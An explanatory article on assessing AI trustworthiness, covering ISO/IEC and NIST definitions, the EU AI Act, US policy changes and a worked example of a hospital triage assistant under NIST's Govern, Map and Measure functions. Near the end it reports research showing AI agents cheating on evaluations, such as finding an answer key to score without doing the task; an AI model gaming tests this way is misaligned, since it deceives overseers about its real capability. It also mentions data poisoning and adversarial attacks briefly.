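# Assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems across several dimensions, and how regulators use the results

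## What a trustworthiness assessment is and who asks for one

A trustworthiness assessment is a structured examination of an AI system against several properties that matter to the people who use it or are affected by it. These properties are called dimensions of trustworthiness, and the usual ones are safety, security, reliability, privacy, fairness and transparency. American documents tend to use the word "characteristic" instead of "dimension", and European ones "requirement". The assessor collects evidence on each dimension separately, and someone then uses the results to decide whether to sell, buy, deploy, change or withdraw the system.

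Governments, standards bodies and research institutes have published many schemes for these assessments since 2019. The best known American one is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires an assessment of systems with "high-risk" uses. A hospital may also want an assessment before it buys software, and an insurer may want one before it covers the hospital. Developers often start one themselves, to find faults before their customers do.

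### Trust and trustworthiness

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can exist without the other. For example, a nurse may trust a poor diagnostic tool and distrust a good one. McLeod calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because the person has good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is trustworthy. Good evidence can mislead, so justified trust is sometimes misplaced. An AI assessment has the same limit because it supplies evidence, and a system that passes can still fail later.

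McLeod writes mostly about trust between people, and many philosophers would hesitate to apply the word to machines. On one influential view, trust is reliance that another party can betray, and an alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner without betraying them. Computer scientists usually use a less demanding definition. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) treats trust in an AI model as the belief that it will keep to a "contract", meaning a stated or implied commitment about its behaviour in a given context.

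Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Such a model can still be useful if its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern to the user. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. A loan officer who learns this can tell when to rely on the score, even though the model's average accuracy is the same. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that nobody can discuss trust in an AI system properly until the contract is explicit, and that different contracts need different methods of evaluation. That is a good argument for assessing dimensions separately, because evidence that a system protects personal data has little bearing on whether its predictions are right.

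In research on how people use machines, trust is calibrated when a user's confidence matches what the system can and cannot do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits this usage to the researchers Lee and See. Overtrust is blind acceptance and undertrust is blanket rejection. According to the same paper, even a perfectly safe system will produce one or the other if no stakeholder understands it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes a stricter condition from older research on automation, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A user who relies on a good system only because its interface looks professional would fail that condition. Experimenters typically test for this by varying the system's trustworthiness and measuring whether people's reliance changes.

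User surveys are therefore a poor substitute for an assessment of the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much empirical work asks people for a single overall rating of their trust, whereas calibration is the relation between that trust and the system's actual capability. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, finds that researchers use "trustworthiness" for both an objective attribute of the system and the user's perception of it. Assessment frameworks assess the objective attribute.

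### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with data feeds, an interface, filters and connections to other software. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence real or virtual environments. The U.S. Code also distinguishes models from systems. It lists "model documentation", which includes performance metrics and training and testing processes, separately from "system documentation", which includes the connections within and between systems and the complications that may result from them.

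*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a dispute over price in a public tender for face-recognition systems at two airports. One vendor offers two systems that use the same open-source models to find and classify faces. They differ in the interface and some workflow connections, and one runs faster. Both went through identical tests of accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability. The authorities regard them as the same product and refuse to pay extra for speed, since passengers are queueing anyway. The vendor responds with its own index, on which the faster system scores higher. On Ferrario's account, the parties have to establish whether speed was among the documented commitments that define proper functioning for such a system, and then compare the two systems on those commitments. Examining the models more closely would not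 settle the dispute.

### What the ISO/IEC definition requires

The most widely cited definition of trustworthiness is the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It comes from *Trustworthiness* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The definition applies to services, data and organisations as well as to technology.

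Because the definition refers to "expectations", the relevant dimensions depend on context. A patient expects different things from triage software than a listener expects from a music recommender. According to a note to the definition, the characteristics that apply depend on the sector, product, data and process. Another note lists fifteen characteristics as examples, including accuracy, controllability, privacy, robustness and usability. The list is open and omits fairness, which someone assessing a system that allocates loans or hospital beds would have to add.

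The definition's other strict requirement is verifiability, which ISO/IEC say includes both measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. A system that works well still doesn't meet the definition if its developer kept no test records, because nobody else can establish that it works.

The definition leaves open whose expectations count when they conflict. A hospital's managers may want software that makes the best use of scarce beds, while an elderly patient expects not to lose a bed because of age. Mehrotra and colleagues call trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. The criticism has some force here, because whoever picks the stakeholders also largely determines which dimensions are assessed.

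### From dimensions to a decision

The frameworks differ in wording and strictness but follow the same sequence. The assessor chooses the dimensions that matter for the intended use and attaches questions or metrics to each. A metric is a defined procedure that yields a number, such as the share of attacks that succeed. The assessor then gathers evidence, which may be test results, design documents, logs or interviews. Someone judges the evidence on each dimension and may combine the judgements into an overall verdict. Another person or body checks the work, and someone with the authority to decide makes a decision.

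A triage assistant like one that Ferrario describes sorts patients arriving at an emergency department into low and high priority. The developer and the hospital might choose to assess its safety, fairness and transparency. For safety, they could count the patients whom the software ranked low but doctors later found to need urgent care. For fairness, they could compare that error rate across age groups, and for transparency, they could check whether a nurse can explain a ranking to a relative. They run the software on past cases, then alongside the staff for some weeks without letting it influence care. If it does well overall but misses urgent cases twice as often among patients over 80 as among everyone else, the assessor has to judge whether that is tolerable. An outside auditor repeats some of the tests and reads the records. The hospital's management can then reject the software, send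 it back for more work, or use it only for younger patients.

No formula covers all of these steps. NIST (2023) leaves the choice of metrics and their threshold values to human judgement. It also warns that analysis can show that a trade-off exists between two dimensions, and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. For example, making a system more accurate may make it less interpretable, and whether that is acceptable depends on the values at stake in the particular setting. NIST wants the people responsible to settle such questions openly and give their reasons. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristic", which counts against letting a high score on one dimension make up for a failure on another.

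*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, makes a similar idea a rule. The assessor must not call an application trustworthy if unacceptable risks remain in any dimension where the need for protection is medium or high. Under that rule, an assessor who rated the triage assistant's errors among the oldest patients as unacceptable could not call it trustworthy, even if its average was good.

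The sequence also has to start again when the system changes. In Ferrario's case, a respiratory disease breaks out, mainly among older people, and new patients no longer resemble those in the software's training data. Each night for about a month, the provider retrains the core model on new hospital data. It also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences by age, and a new kind of explanation that describes what would have changed a patient's ranking. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but a chart review shows that the explanations have become empty and that doctors can no longer use them when talking to families. The provider insists that it is still the same system, while many clinicians want a full and costly re-assessment of the software, which twelve institutions in the country license.

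Under Ferrario's own criterion, an AI system remains the same system only while its function, the requirements that define its proper functioning, and the level at which it meets them all stay the same. By that test, the triage system has probably become a new one, unless its documentation provided for the changes in advance. Read literally, the criterion is strict, since hardly any system performs identically from one month to the next, but Ferrario measures the level with a summary function that can absorb a minor drop in accuracy. Whoever designs that function therefore has considerable influence over when a re-assessment is due.

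### The parties and their instruments

NIST calls everyone with an active role in the life of a system an "AI actor", a term it takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The developer builds the model or the system. EU law uses the related term "provider" for the company that places it on the market. The deployer, such as the hospital, puts the system to use. An auditor examines the developer's or deployer's claims, and may be a colleague from another department, a hired firm or an officially recognised body. Standards bodies write common definitions and procedures. ISO and IEC do this through technical committees in which their national member bodies take part. Regulators enforce the law. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for ignoring the AI RMF.

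NIST notes that developers and deployers may understand the same characteristic differently. A developer may think of reliability as performance on a test set, while a head nurse thinks of how the system performs on the night shift. Patients neither build nor deploy the system but bear much of the risk, so an assessor has to seek out their expectations. NIST advises that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to commission or deploy a system.

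The documents these bodies issue vary widely in how binding they are. A principle states an aim, such as that AI systems should be fair, but gives no procedure for checking whether a system meets it. A voluntary framework breaks such aims down into tasks and questions. Users of the AI RMF, for example, may apply all or some of its parts, and NIST states that the actions in it are not a checklist. A technical standard is more exact, so two assessors who follow it look for the same thing. Companies adopt standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. TS 5723 contains only vocabulary, so a product cannot pass or fail it.

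A law creates duties and usually penalties. It may also give legal effect to the softer instruments. Under EU law, for example, the European Commission requests harmonised standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to have met the legal requirements. A government test differs from all of these because officials examine an AI model themselves. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on the AI Technology Evaluation, for which NIST provides exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas. Such a grade describes only the model, so a hospital that builds a triage system on it still has to assess the rest of the system.

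### How the present frameworks came about

In December 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published draft guidelines that drew more than 500 comments. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), appeared on 8 April 2019. It describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements with a list of questions for checking each one. Organisations tried out the list between June and December 2019, and in July 2020 the group published a revised version for self-assessment, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The OECD adopted its own principles in 2019, in a Recommendation on AI from which NIST later adapted its definition of an AI system.

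In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, the U.S. Congress gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The law calls for methods of developing trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks, as well as common definitions of a dozen named aspects of trustworthiness, including explainability, safety, bias and ethics. It forbids NIST from requiring specific technology products. NIST held three workshops, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, on 26 January 2023.

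The EU AI Act followed in 2024. It sorts AI systems into four risk categories and sets the heaviest duties for high-risk systems. According to Ferrario's summary, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that a product meets the legal requirements, before the system reaches the market. Monitoring continues afterwards, and a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Much of the expert group's ethical guidance therefore has a counterpart in binding law.

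American policy has since changed direction. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST lists the revision as in progress.

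## How frameworks divide trustworthiness into dimensions

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes the management of harmful bias. NIST, which is revising the list, took several of the definitions from ISO documents, including the TS 5723 vocabulary. Other bodies divide trustworthiness differently, and their choices affect what an assessor looks for.

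### NIST's seven characteristics

A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions. NIST includes accuracy here, meaning how close the system's results are to the true values, and wants it measured in realistic tests that represent the expected conditions of use. Such tests matter because performance in use can fall short of a developer's figures. The American software company Epic had reported considerably better performance for its sepsis warning software than University of Michigan researchers did in 2021. They reported that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis in their own hospital, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

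A safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, and had restarted its prediction of her path whenever the classification changed. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary, was looking at a phone. NIST recommends simulation, testing in the intended setting, real-time monitoring and a means of shutting the system down. It gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death.

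Security means keeping a system confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected events, or at least to degrade safely. NIST treats security as resilience plus measures to avoid and respond to attacks. It lists attacks such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay lacked both security and resilience. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users coordinated to make it post racist messages.

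Transparency is the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are interacting with one. NIST doesn't define accountability in this chapter, but says it presupposes transparency. For example, the school district of Houston, Texas, scored its teachers with a company's proprietary algorithm and could dismiss them for low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculation, so in 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial.

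NIST separates explainability, which concerns how a system works, from interpretability, which concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. In NIST's terms, transparency can show "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why". In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model was simple enough to read, and it had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern arose because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A neural network was more accurate on the same data, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because nobody could tell whether it had learned the same dangerous rule.

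NIST uses "privacy" to mean the norms and practices that help to protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. These cover freedom from intrusion and control over what others learn about oneself. AI adds a risk because a model may reveal or infer facts that nobody meant to disclose. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed in 2020 that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could reproduce passages of its training data word for word, including one person's name, email address and telephone number.

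Fairness includes concerns for equality and equity, which NIST wants organisations to address by dealing with harmful bias and discrimination. NIST sets no single standard of fairness because views of it differ between cultures and applications. It sorts bias into three categories: systemic bias in institutions and society, computational and statistical bias in data and algorithms, and human-cognitive bias in the way people interpret information. All three can occur without prejudice or an intention to discriminate. For example, in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a program that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores, turning a systemic bias in American health care into a computational one.

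NIST adds that reducing harmful bias does not by itself make a system fair. For example, a system whose predictions are balanced across ethnic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

### How the characteristics depend on one another

NIST's diagram of the list shows "valid and reliable" as a base beneath the other characteristics because NIST regards it as necessary for trustworthiness. A sepsis warning system that misses most cases is of little use to a hospital, however well it protects patients' records. But validity is not sufficient, and NIST also calls systems undesirable if they are accurate but opaque, or secure but unfair.

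"Accountable and transparent" appears as a vertical box beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to find out whether an opaque system is. The Houston teachers' scores may have been correct, but nobody outside the company could verify them. People affected by a system value transparency for itself, and assessors need it to examine the other characteristics. Transparency also connects the list to the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, which requires that others can verify a system's performance.

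Improving one characteristic can damage another, which can in turn affect others. NIST notes that privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, with consequences for fairness. Suppose a hospital protects privacy by randomly adding or subtracting about ten cases from each count before sharing the figures. This changes the apparent rate of a disease by about 0.1 percentage points in a group of 10,000 patients, but by about 25 points in a group of 40, which makes the smaller group's figure useless. A model built on these data would serve the small group badly even though the hospital applied the same protection to everyone, and an assessor who examined only privacy would still approve the technique.

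These connections help to explain NIST's statement that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The statement makes better sense as a warning about the characteristics that matter in a given use than as a formula that sets the overall result equal to the lowest of the seven scores. NIST gives no common scale for comparing, say, a privacy score with a safety score. It also says that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting and that some matter more than others. For example, few people would call a spam filter untrustworthy because its workings are hard to explain.

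### The same properties in other frameworks

The European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements in 2019. They cover accountability, transparency, fairness and diversity, privacy and the handling of data, technical robustness (which includes safety), human oversight, and effects on society and the environment.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems also cover seven subjects, but most of them are things a provider must do or build in. The seven are risk management; data and data governance; technical documentation; record-keeping; transparency towards deployers; human oversight; and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed testing framework and software toolkit, has eleven principles. The table below arranges all of these by subject, alongside NIST's list.

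| Subject | NIST | EU expert group | AI Act (high-risk systems) | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety | Accuracy | Reproducibility |
| Robustness | Part of valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety | Robustness | Robustness |
| Safety | Safe | Part of technical robustness and safety | Risk management | Safety |
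| Security | Secure and resilient | Part of technical robustness and safety | Cybersecurity | Security |
| Human oversight | No separate entry | Human agency and oversight | Human oversight | Human agency and oversight |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Transparency towards deployers | Transparency |
| Explanation | Explainable and interpretable | Part of transparency | Part of transparency towards deployers | Explainability |
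| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Technical documentation; record-keeping | Accountability |
| Privacy and data | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Data and data governance | Data governance |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No separate subject; checks for bias fall under data governance | Fairness |
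| Society and environment | No separate entry | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate subject | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being |

The rows are approximate because the same word can have different meanings. NIST, for example, treats robustness as another name for generalisability, the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, and places it under validity. It deals with deliberate attacks mainly under security. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, computer scientists tend to use "robustness" for protection against malicious attacks and "generalisation" for performance on unfamiliar data. The EU expert group's requirement of technical robustness and safety covers both, together with accuracy and fallback plans.

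Two assessors could therefore both report that a face-recognition system is robust after running different tests. One might have tested it in poor light, and the other might have tried to fool it with specially printed glasses. To compare their reports, a reader has to look at the tests each assessor ran.

Human oversight is a separate item in both European lists and in Singapore's, but not among NIST's seven characteristics. NIST's chapter does mention human intervention under validity, for errors that a system cannot detect or correct, and under safety. Another part of the AI RMF recommends that organisations define and document their oversight processes. An assessor who uses only the seven headings could still miss human oversight, or note that a human operator is present, as one was in the Uber car, without checking whether that person can do the job.

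Not all American regulators have followed NIST in this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a guide for examiners with sixteen components (OCC, 2026). One of them covers "human-in-the-loop" controls, which usually means that a person must approve an action, and "human-on-the-loop" controls, where a person watches and can step in.

Academic lists vary as much as official ones. Mehrotra and colleagues describe one scheme that puts accountability under fairness, and another that reduces everything to five principles, including beneficence and justice. They also cite Toney and others, who found that governments and researchers use trustworthy AI terms with different frequency. A property can be examined under almost any heading, so these differences do not show that any particular list is wrong. Leaving a property out does more harm, because an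 assessor may then never ask about it.

### The revision of NIST's list

The content of these lists is partly a political choice, as the current revision of the AI RMF shows. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA) orders the removal of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, in a passage on free speech and "American values". The plan still asks NIST to help develop the science of measuring AI models, and suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

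The Commerce Department had already deleted mentions of AI fairness, safety and "responsible AI" from a request for outside researchers to collaborate with it, according to *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), an April Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast.

How much the instruction would change the framework depends on how literally NIST takes it. The chapter that defines the seven characteristics contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change". It mentions equity once, in the definition of fairness, and diversity once, in advice to seek a wider range of opinions. The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion" appears in the part of the framework on an organisation's workforce, and the risk of large-scale misinformation appears in NIST's July 2024 supplement on generative AI. A narrow edit could leave all seven headings in place, while a broader one might also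 remove the account of systemic bias, or the passages about inequitable outcomes and sustainability in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

NIST has not yet shown which it intends. It offers only the 2023 version for download on its framework page and gives no date for the next one. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a version adapted to critical infrastructure, so it has continued to build on the existing framework.

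The administration's case rests on free speech. According to the plan, government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI systems, and the systems that federal agencies buy should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The argument is strongest for misinformation. Somebody has to decide what is true before a statement can be called misinformation, and a company that wants to please the government may suppress lawful opinions as a precaution. People who disagree about what equity requires may also not want a measurement agency to settle the question in what it presents as technical guidance.

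Critics respond that the government is now applying political pressure itself. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argues that the administration used to complain of online censorship and is now demanding it. It sees serious problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Even R Street, a free-market think tank that welcomes the plan's light regulation, worries about government overreach in its measures against "woke AI".

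Those measures include an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. Bloomberg Government's *Defining AI Bias Challenges Companies Under New Trump AI Plan* (2025) quotes the order's demand that language models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and reports that companies were closely testing their systems for anything the administration might construe as bias. In effect, the government is adding ideological neutrality as a dimension while removing references to others. This weakens the claim that the changes merely take politics out of AI assessment.

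Other critics defend the deleted subjects on technical grounds. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, says the plan removes scientific and technical foundations from federal AI policy, and includes systemic bias among the subjects at risk. The instruction doesn't mention systemic bias, so this criticism depends on a broad reading of it. Still, the sepsis and cost-prediction cases show that errors can concentrate in particular hospitals or groups, and assessors need some way to look for them, whatever the framework calls the problem. New America, another think tank, argued before the plan appeared that safety, fairness and accountability have support in both parties, and that Donald Trump's first administration pursued the same objectives in Executive Order 13960. The Federation of American Scientists praised the plan's support for research on interpretability and control but said the omissions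 would weaken American leadership on the social problems that AI raises.

For companies, the effect may be modest at first. Arnold & Porter (2025) advise in *America's AI Action Plan* that deployers who have relied on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against the deleted risks. The framework is voluntary, and a hospital can still test its software for unequal error rates. The deletion is more likely to hurt a hospital that has never considered unequal error rates, because it depends on the list to learn about this risk.

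On 29 September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), reports that some agencies still write "AI". NIST has renamed its web page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017), but its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". Although "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities elsewhere, "SI" in recent NIST documents therefore refers to the same technology as "AI" in older ones.

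### What the lists fit badly

All these lists mainly cover whether a system does its job properly and without harming people. They are less helpful for assessing a model that does a dangerous job well. For example, a model that can break into computer networks may be accurate, reliable and fully transparent. Its developer may also protect it against theft, the main concern of NIST's definition of security, while its users attack other people's systems with it.

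NIST's text touches on the problem by extending resilience to the "abuse or misuse" of a model and including danger to property in its definition of safety. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a survey of language models by Liu and others that makes resistance to misuse a separate dimension. That dimension helps in judging whether a model refuses harmful requests, but is little help in judging what the model could do if someone got around the refusal. Refusals and capabilities need separate tests. A model with weak safeguards and little skill may be less dangerous than a highly skilled one with good safeguards, particularly if users can download the skilled model and remove its safeguards.

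It is also unclear what a good score for hacking skill would be, because a company looking for flaws in its own software needs a skilled model, and so does a criminal. Evaluators therefore often measure "uplift", the difference between what people can do with and without a model's help. Uplift depends on the people as well as the model, since a novice may gain more than an expert or may be unable to use the help at all, so it fits poorly into a list of a system's own properties. NIST is working on uplift outside the AI RMF. On 24 November 2026 its centre for testing AI models, now abbreviated CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

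The lists are also hard to apply to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. NIST defines accuracy as closeness to true values, which suits a program that gives one answer at a time. An agent that books a business trip may take a hundred steps. If each step has a 99% chance of success and the agent cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete the task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Real agents correct some errors, so this figure is too pessimistic for many tasks. But some actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cannot be undone. Assessors have to test complete tasks and give particular attention to such actions.

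An agent's permissions matter as much as its accuracy. An agent that can only read a calendar poses less risk than the same agent with access to a bank account. None of the four lists in the table has a separate heading for permissions, though an assessor could examine them under safety, security or human oversight. The OCC guide addresses them more directly. Its first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use", and it includes a method for sorting agents into risk tiers.

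NIST has begun to address agents through its work on cybersecurity. NIST (2026) has published a draft classification of attacks on machine-learning systems that concentrates on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them, with comments open until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 participants discussed harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as from attacks. One task it leaves for future work is clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong. Agents make this question of accountability harder to answer because one company may have trained the model, another may have connected it to a bank account, and a customer may have given the instruction that led to a payment.

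## What the NIST framework asks developers to do

The main part of the AI RMF, which NIST calls the Core, divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, an organisation sets its rules and responsibilities. Under Map, a team describes a system's purpose and setting and works out what could go wrong. Under Measure, the team tests for those risks, and under Manage, the organisation decides what to do about the results. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) breaks the functions down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

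NIST words most subcategories as outcomes and lets organisations choose the method. Govern 1.6, for example, calls for a properly resourced way to inventory AI systems, which might be a spreadsheet at a small firm and a dedicated database at a bank. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for reaching the outcomes. Organisations can work through the functions in any order, although NIST expects most of them to set up Govern first and then start with Map. It also expects them to return to earlier functions, for instance when a test reveals a risk the team missed during mapping.

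NIST calls the checks on an AI system TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system matches its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. Software that correctly applies an outdated triage guideline would pass verification but fail validation. NIST has run evaluations of this kind since the late 1960s, starting with automated fingerprint identification. The vocabulary for AI is still unsettled. In August 2026, NIST asked for comments on its definitions and on a draft method for designing assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

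The triage assistant shows how the functions fit together. In this example, a company is developing it with one hospital as its first customer, and all the numbers are illustrative.

### Govern

Under the Govern function, senior managers set policies based on the organisation's goals, the laws that apply to it and the amount of risk its leaders will accept. NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3). The resulting rules and named roles cover every AI system the organisation builds, buys or uses.

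Govern 1 sets out the rules, including how often to review them and how to retire a system safely. Govern 2 covers responsibilities and training. Govern 4 covers the organisation's culture, such as whether staff document risks and share information about incidents. Govern 5 covers feedback from people outside the development team, and Govern 6 covers faults in other companies' software and data.

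Govern 3 covers both workforce diversity and a policy on who oversees AI systems and how. In the revision that the White House has ordered, NIST might delete the whole category to remove its references to diversity, equity and inclusion. That would also remove the policy on human oversight, unless NIST moved it elsewhere.

At the triage company, the board puts a senior doctor in charge of clinical safety and gives her the power to stop a release. The board also requires all software affecting emergency care to get the company's most thorough testing (Govern 1.3). The assistant runs on another firm's servers, so the company and the hospital agree on what the nurses will do if those servers fail (Govern 6.2).

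### Map

Under Map, the organisation works out what a particular system is for and whom it could affect. It draws on applicable laws, experience with similar systems, public reports of incidents and feedback from outsiders. NIST recommends a team that has varied expertise and is in contact with users and affected communities, because the people in charge of one stage of a system's life often cannot see or control the others. For example, a programmer working on a hospital system may not know that a single nurse handles all new arrivals at night.

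The team documents the system's purpose and setting and the organisation's risk tolerance (Map 1), then the system's task and knowledge limits (Map 2). It compares the expected benefits with the financial costs and other drawbacks, and defines how people will oversee the system (Map 3). It examines components from other suppliers (Map 4) and estimates the likelihood and size of each effect on people (Map 5). By then the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead, and stopping then is usually cheaper than withdrawing a finished product.

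The triage company defines the assistant's intended use as suggesting a high or low priority for adults who walk into the emergency department. A nurse makes the final decision. The intended use excludes children and patients who arrive by ambulance.

The team identifies three main risks with help from nurses, doctors and patients' representatives. The assistant may rank urgent patients as low priority. It may do so more often for patients aged 80 or over, whose symptoms tend to be less typical. Nurses may also come to accept its suggestions without checking them. The company and the hospital agree on a limit for each risk before testing starts, and decide to go ahead.

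### Measure

Under Measure, a company tests its system for the risks listed under Map and documents the results for use in decisions under Manage. Technical staff usually run the tests. NIST also asks for regular involvement from independent assessors or from internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system (Measure 1.3), so a company can follow the framework without hiring an outsider.

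The team first chooses its metrics, starting with the most significant risks (Measure 1.1). It also has to record which risks and characteristics it will not or cannot measure. The triage company, for example, cannot find out before release whether nurses will lose their triage skills after years of using the software. If it writes this down, the hospital knows to look for the problem later.

Measure 2 covers the tests themselves. The company documents its test data, metrics and tools (Measure 2.1). When its tests involve nurses or patients, it follows the rules for protecting human participants and chooses a group that represents the relevant population (2.2). It tests under conditions similar to those of real use (2.3) and keeps monitoring the system after release (2.4). The next seven subcategories each cover one of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI.

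| Subcategory | Characteristic | What NIST asks for | Possible check on the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Valid and reliable | Demonstrate both, and document the limits of generalising to new conditions | Compare its rankings with doctors' later judgements, at more than one hospital |
| 2.6 | Safe | Demonstrate that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that the system can fail safely | Cut off the patient records during a test and see whether it hands over to the nurse |
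| 2.7 | Secure and resilient | Evaluate and document | Try to change a ranking by tampering with a record |
| 2.8 | Accountable and transparent | Examine and document the risks | Trace a ranking back to the software version and the nurse who acted on it |
| 2.9 | Explainable and interpretable | Explain the model and interpret its output in context | Ask nurses what a ranking means and when they should doubt it |
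| 2.10 | Privacy-enhanced | Examine and document the risk | Search outputs and logs for patients' personal details |
| 2.11 | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Evaluate and document | Compare miss rates by age, sex and language |

NIST expects the organisation to demonstrate that its system is valid and safe. For security, transparency, privacy and fairness, it asks the organisation only to examine the system and record the results. A company that finds its assistant unfair and documents this has therefore met Measure 2.11. Correcting the fault falls under the Manage function.

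Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing models, which is not one of the seven characteristics. The organisation checks whether its tests and metrics are effective under Measure 2.13. AI agents have made this check harder. NIST (2026) reports that its centre for testing AI models has published research on how agents try to cheat on standardised evaluations. For example, an agent that finds the answer key can score well without being able to do the task.

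The triage company sets one metric and one threshold for each of its three risks, and gets these results:

| Risk | Metric | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses urgent patients | Share of urgent patients whom it ranks as low priority | At most 5% | 4% |
| It misses more of the older ones | Miss rate at age 80 and over, minus the miss rate below 80 | At most 2 percentage points | 5 points |
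| Nurses accept wrong rankings | Share of deliberately wrong rankings that nurses correct in a simulation | At least 90% | 95% |

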